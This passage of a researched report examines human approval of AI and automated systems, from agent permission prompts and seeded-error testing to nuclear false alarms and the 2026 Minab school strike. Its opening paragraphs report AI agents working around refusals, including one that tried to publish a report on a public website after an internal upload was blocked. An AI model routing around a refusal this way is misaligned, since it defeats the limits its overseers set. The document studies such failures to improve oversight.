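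Refusal is hard to design for because an agent that can't do something one way may try another. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent continue in a different way, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had meant to set. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the automated check stopped it.

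Anthropic's software gives the agent the reason for a refusal and instructs it to find a safer method without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and prompts a person to decide. Mistaken refusals do little harm under this design because the agent usually finds another way to do legitimate work, but a hostile or overeager agent also gets several more attempts. A human approver should be able to refuse an outcome ("this report must not leave the company") as well as a command, and the software should apply that refusal to every later step.

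### Whether refusing is safe for the approver

When harmful requests are rare, even a careful reviewer can refuse more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose the reviewer with 400 requests a day wrongly refuses just 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. At a miss rate of 40 per cent, the reviewer will make four wrong refusals a day and one correct refusal about every four days. Colleagues will experience about 17 needless delays for each harmful request the reviewer stops. A manager who judges the reviewer by complaints or speed will therefore push them towards approving everything.

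*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve and that managers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, but they do not test these measures. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

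A few arrangements would make it easier for reviewers to refuse a request. Refusing can take as few clicks as approving. A refusal can send the request to a second person instead of cancelling it, so that a mistaken refusal causes an hour's delay rather than the loss of a contract. Managers can judge a refusal by what the reviewer could see at the time, and they can tell reviewers in writing that they expect many wrong refusals for each right one.

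### Seeded errors

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is the right standard, but it is slow to apply. In the example above, a harmful request gets through about every six working days, and the organisation may discover it months later or never, so it needs quicker measures in the meantime.

The most direct test of an approval step is the seeded error, a known error that a tester places in the reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic's experiment gave each person one seeded error. The researchers changed only the text on the screen, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

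A good result is stronger evidence when the test contains more seeded errors. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 90 per cent, the chance of catching all 29 of 29 seeded errors is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent, and the chance is smaller still if the true rate is lower. A perfect score on 29 errors therefore supports a catch rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A perfect score on 28 falls just short, because the chance is 5.2 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit. To support a catch rate of at least 99 per cent, the reviewer must catch 299 out of 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 per cent. The number needed for any catch rate *r* is ln 0.05 / ln *r*, rounded up.

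| Catch rate to support, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if all are caught | Needed if one is missed | Working days to place them (all caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 73 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 148 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 748 |

The last column is based on each reviewer handling 400 requests a day, with one seeded error in every 1,000 requests, about as often as real ones occur. At that rate, it would take about three years to support a claim that one reviewer catches 99 per cent of errors. The tester could seed one error every day, but errors would then be more than three times as common as usual and therefore easier to find. Ten reviewers together would meet the required 299 seeded errors in 75 days, but their average could be good even if one of them caught very few.

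The calculation assumes that the reviewer's catch rate stays constant, so seeding errors only in the morning will overstate the catch rate of someone who tires by the afternoon. The tester must also choose the number of seeded errors in advance, because a perfect run proves much less if the test was repeated until one appeared.

The greater weakness is that seeded errors include only those the tester thought of. A reviewer may catch every altered invoice in a test and still miss a payment that looks right because the supplier database is wrong. Testers could check for such common causes by placing some errors in the database or the AI's summary rather than in the request.

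Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people try to score well on it. They also warn that managers could use this kind of monitoring as surveillance. They suggest giving a reviewer who misses a seeded error a break, a different task or retraining.

### Review times and refusal rates

Software can easily record how long each review takes. A reviewer who approves a 40-page contract in four seconds hasn't read it, and review times that fall while requests become more complex are a warning. Longer reviews aren't necessarily better, though. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who were told the consequence of a request decided about five seconds faster than people who saw the log, and they didn't approve more harmful requests. An experienced reviewer may be quick because they know where to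 look, and a reviewer who knows they're being timed can leave the window open to make the review look longer.

Refusal rates are even easier to misread. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. Its experiment with the dangerous command supports this, but the percentage alone does not. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent and a reviewer who approves everything without looking approves 100 per cent. Over a day of 400 requests, the two differ by less than one refusal on average. A refusal rate can also fall either because the reviewer has stopped checking or because the AI system has improved. Testers can use seeded errors to distinguish between the two, because they know which of those requests should be refused.

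Asking reviewers how much control they feel they have can't replace testing the approval step. In Yan's experiment, people reported about the same high level of control under all three arrangements, even though those with standing rules blocked a third fewer overreaching actions than those asked to approve each action.

### Comprehension checks

A comprehension check tests whether approvers understand what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a demanding version for companies that use AI to develop AI. An independent auditor chooses a finished piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The people being questioned have to explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display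 material, but not to produce answers.

The meeting follows soon after the notice, so that nobody has time to study what they should already know. Auditors ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. If nobody can, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. The company doesn't discipline anyone for failing, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't understand.

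Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic as for seeded errors to calculate how many audits are likely to find at least one failure. If a quarter of a company's work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If a twentieth would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance.

The proposal is untested, and it measures something different from a miss rate. A person can explain a system well and still approve a dangerous change to it when busy. Nervous people and those working in a second language may appear to understand less than they do, so Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for this. An audit is most useful for detecting when a team has signed off work that none of its members can explain. A test with seeded errors can fail to detect this if the errors are simple enough to catch without understanding the work.

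## Human approval in nuclear warning and launch

A country with nuclear weapons wants an approval chain that never allows a launch by mistake but launches promptly when the leader gives a genuine order, even with enemy missiles on the way. These goals conflict because a person who stops to question an order makes a mistaken launch less likely but also makes it harder to launch promptly. Designers therefore let some people in the chain use their own judgment and require others to follow orders.

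### From sensor to launch crew

The conflict is sharpest under launch on warning, a plan to fire missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A missile from a Russian silo takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. The details of the American chain are secret, but for the slower case it runs roughly as follows, with timings estimated by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, and other analysts.

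| Stage | Who acts | Minutes | Judge or obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites that sense the heat of a rocket engine, then radars some minutes later | About 1 for the satellites | Neither |
| Assessment | Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command | About 3 | Judge whether the warning is genuine |
| Decision | The president, after a briefing by commanders | 6 to 10, sometimes less | Judge whether and how to respond |
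| Order | Officers in a Pentagon command centre | 1 to 2 | Obey, once a code confirms the president's identity |
| Launch | Missile crews | 1 to 2 in silos, about 15 in submarines | Obey, once the codes in the order match |

Leaders who are not under attack may have days or weeks to deliberate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

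Only the warning officers and the president are supposed to use their own judgment. Launch officers work in pairs, and both must act before a missile can fly, which protects against a rogue officer. This does not protect against a false warning that has convinced the president, because the crews never see the warning. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

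### How procedure created danger in 1962

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used American nuclear close calls to compare Perrow's theory of normal accidents with high reliability theory, which holds that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology almost without accidents. The American arsenal had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which made it seem a hard case for Perrow's theory. Sagan found many more close calls than that record suggested, and some happened because people followed procedure.

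During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Air Force fitted nuclear warheads to missiles at Vandenberg, its test base in California, but kept one missile aside for a test flight that was already scheduled. On 26 October, with American forces on their highest alert of the Cold War, the base launched that missile over the Pacific. An observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. Nobody at Vandenberg had orders to cancel the test, and officials in Washington do not seem to have thought about it.

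The next day an American U-2 spy plane flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The pilot was navigating by the stars, lost them in the northern lights and strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters to protect him. Under the alert rules, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles instead of their ordinary ones, and only the pilots' own restraint prevented them from firing. The U-2 got home before the Soviet and American fighters met.

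In both cases, nobody gave the instruction to cancel a routine flight, an omission that STPA classes as an unsafe control action. An alert changes the rules for hundreds of units at once. Each unit knows its own new rules, but its ordinary activity can become dangerous because of what another unit has just done. Nobody at Vandenberg or in Alaska had the task of looking for such combinations.

On 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the warning was false when no explosion occurred.

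### False warnings from 1979 to 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert after about six minutes. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes this incident and the next.

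On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber command showed two approaching missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and the numbers on the bomber command's screens made no sense, so officers again called off the alert. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted as attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed 46-cent computer chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another alert three days later.

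Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported one American missile, then four more. He judged the alarm false because he thought a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

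On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. It was rising off Norway on a path like that of an American submarine missile. Officers activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could authorise a nuclear response. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crew.

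The four classes of cause apply to these incidents as follows:

| Incident | Class | What would change the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenberg test, 1962 | Rules followed | An order to suspend tests that the base ignored |
| Nuclear-armed fighters, 1962 | Rules followed | None likely: the alert rules required the weapons |
| Moorestown, 1962 | Rules followed, possibly a broken rule | A ban on running test tapes during an alert |
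| Simulated attack, 1979 | Rules followed, possibly a broken rule | Proof that somebody loaded the data against instructions |
| Failed chip, 1980 | Component failure; rules followed in the message design | None likely |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Rules followed | A satellite outside its specification |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Broken rule or drift | Records of whether Moscow usually passed on such notices |

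Only the 1980 incident began with a broken part, and it caused a false alarm because the message format made a wrong digit look like an attack. NORAD had been running tests on its operational computers because it had no separate test facility, and it built one after 1979.

### What Petrov's case can support

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons often have Petrov in mind. Chatham House, the London institute, treats him as an example of people who averted catastrophe by acting against protocol. If that is right, his case is awkward evidence for a rule that requires a human, because the training and discipline that come with the job push people towards following protocol. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders. He was an engineer,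 and believed that another officer on the same shift would have raised the alarm.

How far Petrov departed from protocol is less certain. Keating writes that he decided not to alert his superiors, but in Petrov's own account he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. Since his post existed to assess warnings, he may have been doing his job, though with more independence than his instructions were meant to allow. In either case, he knew how the system could fail, had a second source of evidence, and had enough authority for his superiors to accept his answer. A rule requiring a human does not provide these advantages, and a launch crew has none of them.

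His reasoning was sound because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that in calm times the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, that a sensor never misses an attack, and that it raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. All of these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the circumstances:

| Situation | Real warnings in a million days | False warnings in a million days | Chance that a warning is real |
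|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, calm times | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Two must agree, but a tenth of false alarms affect both | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| One sensor, in a crisis that makes attack 1,000 times likelier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

An officer can dismiss a warning from one sensor with almost no checking in calm times, but the same warning may well be real in a crisis. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad, so his decision took more nerve than the first row suggests.

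Sceptics reply that other checks would have prevented a launch if Petrov had passed the warning on. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have launched on satellite data alone and would have waited for radar, which would have found nothing. The American incidents support this view, since officers in 1979 and 1980 consulted other sensors and stopped well short of a launch decision.

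The reply is probably right that one officer was not the only safeguard against a nuclear war. But it relies largely on the radar, an independent source of information, so it does little to support the argument that a human makes the chain safe. It also assumes that Petrov's superiors would have weighed the radar properly after a trained officer told them the attack was real.

The record is also biased. In all five false warnings described here, from Moorestown to the Norwegian rocket, people avoided a nuclear response. By the calculation used for seeded errors, five successes out of five support, with 95 per cent confidence, a catch rate of only at least about 55 per cent. American warning officers also dismissed many less famous alarms. A 1980 Senate report counted about 150 in 18 months that were serious enough to need a threat assessment. At the same confidence level, 150 successes out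 of 150 would support a catch rate of at least 98 per cent.

Neither figure can be fully trusted, because a failure might have left nobody to record it. The listed incidents are also mostly American. Chatham House notes that little is known about accidents in most nuclear-armed states, and that governments often play down those they admit. Nor can the incidents show whether people in Petrov's position would recognise a real attack, since an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have the same perfect record as he did.

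Chatham House also describes how poorly the routine of nuclear work suits human attention, since operators must stay vigilant for an order that almost certainly will not come. In 2013 the US Air Force found an officer asleep with a door open that should have been shut, and in 2014 it suspended 34 launch officers for cheating on proficiency tests. Severe inspections can make matters worse by leading people to hide their errors.

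### What governments have promised about AI

Governments have agreed more readily to keep humans in control of the launch decision than of the information behind it. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain go further by promising human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", where "informing" covers the work of warning officers.

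In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. That principle applies only to the last step, carrying out the order, so it would be met even if a president gave the order because of a false AI assessment and a crew turned its keys.

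Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens run by a language model. The Biden-Xi statement would permit this arrangement, because a human would still be making the decision. Lin also asks whether the phrase extends to assessing warnings and recommending targets.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in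 favour.

Their objections differed, according to *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring. Pakistan thought the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences between national systems. A country could therefore vote against the text without wanting machines to launch missiles. The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

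Accounts vary on how much the American nuclear system already uses AI. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, reports that in March the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the members of Congress who oversee defence that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast streams of data.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI, such as planning and intelligence analysis. Intelligence analysis can still shape a nuclear decision, even though it doesn't count as a nuclear operation.

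### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes three ways AI could make warnings more accurate. Software can use an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is a missile. The manufacturer Northrop Grumman was working on this for the US Space Force in 2024. Software can also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment.

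These methods would have helped in some of the historical cases. Comparing heat signatures might have shown that the 1983 signal was sunlight, and a check for strange readings should have caught the meaningless numbers of 1980. The simulated attack of 1979 is a harder case because it was designed to look real. A program that judged only the incoming data could have confirmed the attack with high confidence. The officers learned that it was false by asking the stations what their sensors had detected. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a large rocket rising, but the crew had not received Norway's letter about the launch.

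Agahi similarly distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a threat, which takes political and military context that an AI system may not have. Paul Scharre made the best-known form of this objection when he asked, in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" The objection is strong against software that interprets an enemy's intentions but weaker against software that recognises missiles, since countries have test-fired many of them.

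Suppose AI removed nine tenths of the false alarms in the calm-times example, leaving 100 in a million days instead of 1,000. That would be a real gain, because each false alarm is a chance for a fatal mistake. Yet only about 1 per cent of the remaining warnings would be real. An officer who rarely saw a false alarm, and knew that a very good system had already screened this warning, would find that hard to believe. The remaining false alarms would also be the ones the software had failed to filter out, and they might be more convincing to a person too.

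### A narrower judgement, with a human still deciding

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that a leader can receive correct information and still fail to give it proper weight, a problem that better accuracy would not fix. They attribute this partly to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

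In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Each person first considered one of two versions of the strike, and later saw both side by side.

| | Strike killing 100,000 civilians | Strike killing 2 million civilians |
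|---|---|---|
| Support when people saw only that strike | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Support when people saw both | About 35% | 5.1% |

When people saw the casualty figure for just one strike, twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only four percentage points. Seeing both strikes side by side made the larger one look terrible and the smaller one look moderate, and support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent. Everyone had accurate casualty figures in both cases. Whoever draws up the list of options, which could be an AI system, can therefore influence the choice without making a false statement.

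According to Slovic and Lin, AI adds to the pressure by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In their imaginary exercise, an AI system detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads this as possible preparation. The danger grows even though the detection is correct and a human interprets it. Information can also be false, as in the 2026 intelligence report about a Chinese ship that Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

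The experiment is good evidence that accurate information is not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, which played no part in it. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, rather than a president with advisers in the room. Human staff also draw up lists of options, and a well-designed AI system might present the consequences more fully than they do.

Other experiments did test AI advice, though not on nuclear decisions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors helped,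 but people with the advice still declined far less often than those without it.

For a warning officer, "I don't know" can be the most valuable answer, because it prompts people to check the sensors again. Trained officers may give it more readily than volunteers do. But if AI advice makes them even somewhat less willing to give it, the chain loses part of what the human was there to add, even though the organisation chart hasn't changed.

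### Proposals for reviews, limits and more time

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out regular, independent reviews of how its weapons could be used by accident, by misjudgement or without authority. It says these reviews should cover AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them, but AI may undermine both assumptions. The organisation also wants the reviews to cover intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, where AI is already in use, as well as launch decisions.

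A review based only on descriptions of a system can fail as the reviews of the Mars Polar Lander did. Nuclear reviewers should also watch warning officers handle realistic false alarms, including some in which the AI system gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The 1979 incident shows why these drills should not be run on the live system. On a separate system, officers know they are in a drill, so the measured miss rate will probably be too low. A measured miss rate would be more useful for nuclear warning than for any other approval chain, but nuclear warning is also one of the hardest places to measure it.

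States could also limit AI's role in warning. One possible rule would let an AI system lower the officers' confidence in a warning, for example by identifying a faulty sensor, but never raise it. Two other kinds of sensor would still have to detect the attack. This rule would increase the risk of dismissing a real attack, which matters less for a country whose submarines could retaliate after the country was hit than for one whose missiles are all in silos. The rule is compatible with the American, British and French objection to the UN resolution, which was that AI has benefits in this area.

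The oldest proposal is to give leaders more time to decide. Sam Nunn, the former senator who co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has argued for this for many years. The most direct way would be to abandon launch on warning. A president who did not have to fire before the warheads landed could wait for radar data, telephone Moscow or find a launch notice like the letter Norway sent. Defenders of launch on warning answer that an enemy might be tempted to strike if it could destroy the silos before the missiles were launched.

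AI could in principle give leaders extra minutes by speeding up the assessment. The UN resolution expresses concern that AI will instead shorten the time for decisions, and Kimball warns that speed may come at the expense of human oversight. Whether leaders get more time depends on how governments use the minutes saved. If a faster assessment leads commanders to expect a faster decision, the president gets no extra time, and the officers who assess the warning have less time to question it.

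## Human approval in military targeting

People who approve conventional attacks make far more decisions than people who control nuclear weapons, and most of the targets they see are genuine. An air defence crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire, while staff who plan strikes on buildings may have years to check their targets if they start before a war begins.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

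Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles either automatically or after an operator approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic challenge used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight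 path changed.

Faulty equipment contributed to the accident, but the crew followed the rules. The track met every criterion for firing, but the criteria were very broad, and the crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms.

In a review summary published in January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the computer mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at all of them would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

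In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, traces the problem to crew training. Crews practised set drills in a culture that taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. He argues that an automated system is in effect fully automatic if its crew lacks the training to question it, even when the procedures give them the final decision. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but Hawley's argument implies that this would help little if crews can't tell when the computer is wrong.

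In the Navy case, an officer unintentionally removed the human safeguard. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit kept its launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When the screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, the officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The battery fired at once because it was in automatic mode.

### The school in Minab

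On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the same total, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported higher figures.

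The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. It ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound, the Associated Press reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The mission described the school as "clearly identifiable" and found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

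The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, and the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American forces in the Middle East as head of Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the error was in choosing that building. The choice could still have been a mistake, because a planner who believed the school was part of a naval base would also have aimed at its centre. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had no American account of how staff chose the target.

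### How the school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The sequence below depends on satellite images and on journalists' sources, most of them anonymous.

1. A wall separated the school from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that NPR reviewed for Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
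2. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times reported this, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
3. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.
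4. Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. Middle East Eye attributes this to a New York Times report based on people briefed on the investigation. The New York Times also reported that the images were seven years old.
5. American targeting doctrine includes a step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The step is optional, and the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether anyone carried it out. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.
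6. Commanders approved the site as one of more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours.

Planners did much of this work on Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for sorting drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system now combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. It can draw up and rank lists of targets, and suggest which unit should attack each one and with what weapon. Palantir added Anthropic's Claude model in late 2024. According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

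Military lawyers examine the standing target list, and human reviewers normally check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to former officers who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who saw only the old data had little reason to ask, so the comparison that could have exposed the error was unlikely to happen unless someone already suspected a problem.

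This is the kind of common-cause failure that extra approvers do almost nothing to prevent. Everyone who relied on the database entry would have read that the site was military. An outside source would have contradicted the entry, and one was easy to find, since Reuters came across the school in Iranian business listings.

Targets listed well before the war could have been checked in advance, so the pace of the first day explains less than it seems to. If a fresh check of each target takes an hour, a thousand checks would occupy 125 people for an eight-hour shift, which might be hard to arrange as a war begins. But Central Command once had ten people working to prevent civilian harm, and they could have done the same checks beforehand in two and a half working weeks. By the time of the strike the team had one member, who would have needed 25 weeks. Planners added hundreds of sites in the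 last weeks before the war, according to The Washington Post as cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Nobody could have checked those far in advance, but if the school had been on the list for years as part of the base, there was ample time to check it.

### What the competing accounts imply

Officials and journalists have given several explanations, which place the causes in different classes.

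| Explanation | Reported by | Class it suggests | What the inquiry could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers worked from stale data | Albergotti, from former officials and people familiar with the campaign | Rules followed by the reviewers; drift in the upkeep of the database | Whether anything they saw showed the age of the entry |
| Commanders passed over warnings that the data was old | CNN, from anonymous sources | Broken rule, or drift if commanders did this routinely | Whether a rule required them to stop, and whether a warning covered this site |
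| The Pentagon had cut the staff who protect civilians | Bloomberg, from officials involved in the inquiry | Rules followed, with the cuts as a latent condition | Whether a full team would have reviewed this site |
| Staff expected Maven to catch stale data | Bloomberg, from the same inquiry | Rules followed or drift; component failure only if Maven's specification included this task | What the specification required and what staff had learned to expect |

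The second explanation conflicts most sharply with the first. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders approved strikes despite database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If that is right, the approvers had reason to doubt the entry.

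A commander who ignored such a warning when it was the only one on a list of 1,000 targets made a very different decision from one who saw it on half the list. In the second case, the order to strike so many targets at once may have made it impractical to heed the warnings, much as more than 100 alarms overwhelmed the operators at Three Mile Island.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's investigation, which drew on officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. The headline overstates the findings, in which reliance on AI is one cause among several. Planners used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag the outdated intelligence on Minab, but it did not. Expecting software to do a check that nobody has confirmed it does is a form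 of automation complacency. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The same investigation found that no official responsible for preventing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Teams of these officials used to help compile lists of places not to strike, including schools. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers argue that cuts to these teams left the Pentagon unable to meet duties that Congress had imposed, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. If they are right, the officials who made the cuts may have broken a rule, even if everyone who later handled the target followed the rules.

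Accounts also differ on whether software chose the school. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's sources thought the compound more likely came from a list that people had compiled over decades, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause. These accounts are compatible if Maven recommended a site that analysts had entered in the database long before. In that case, keeping AI out of the process would not have removed the error, although a slower process might have given people more time to find it.

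The inquiry could settle most of this. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The investigation was still unpublished in late October. An American official told Cohen that it was delayed for further inquiry because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Other sources told him that Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

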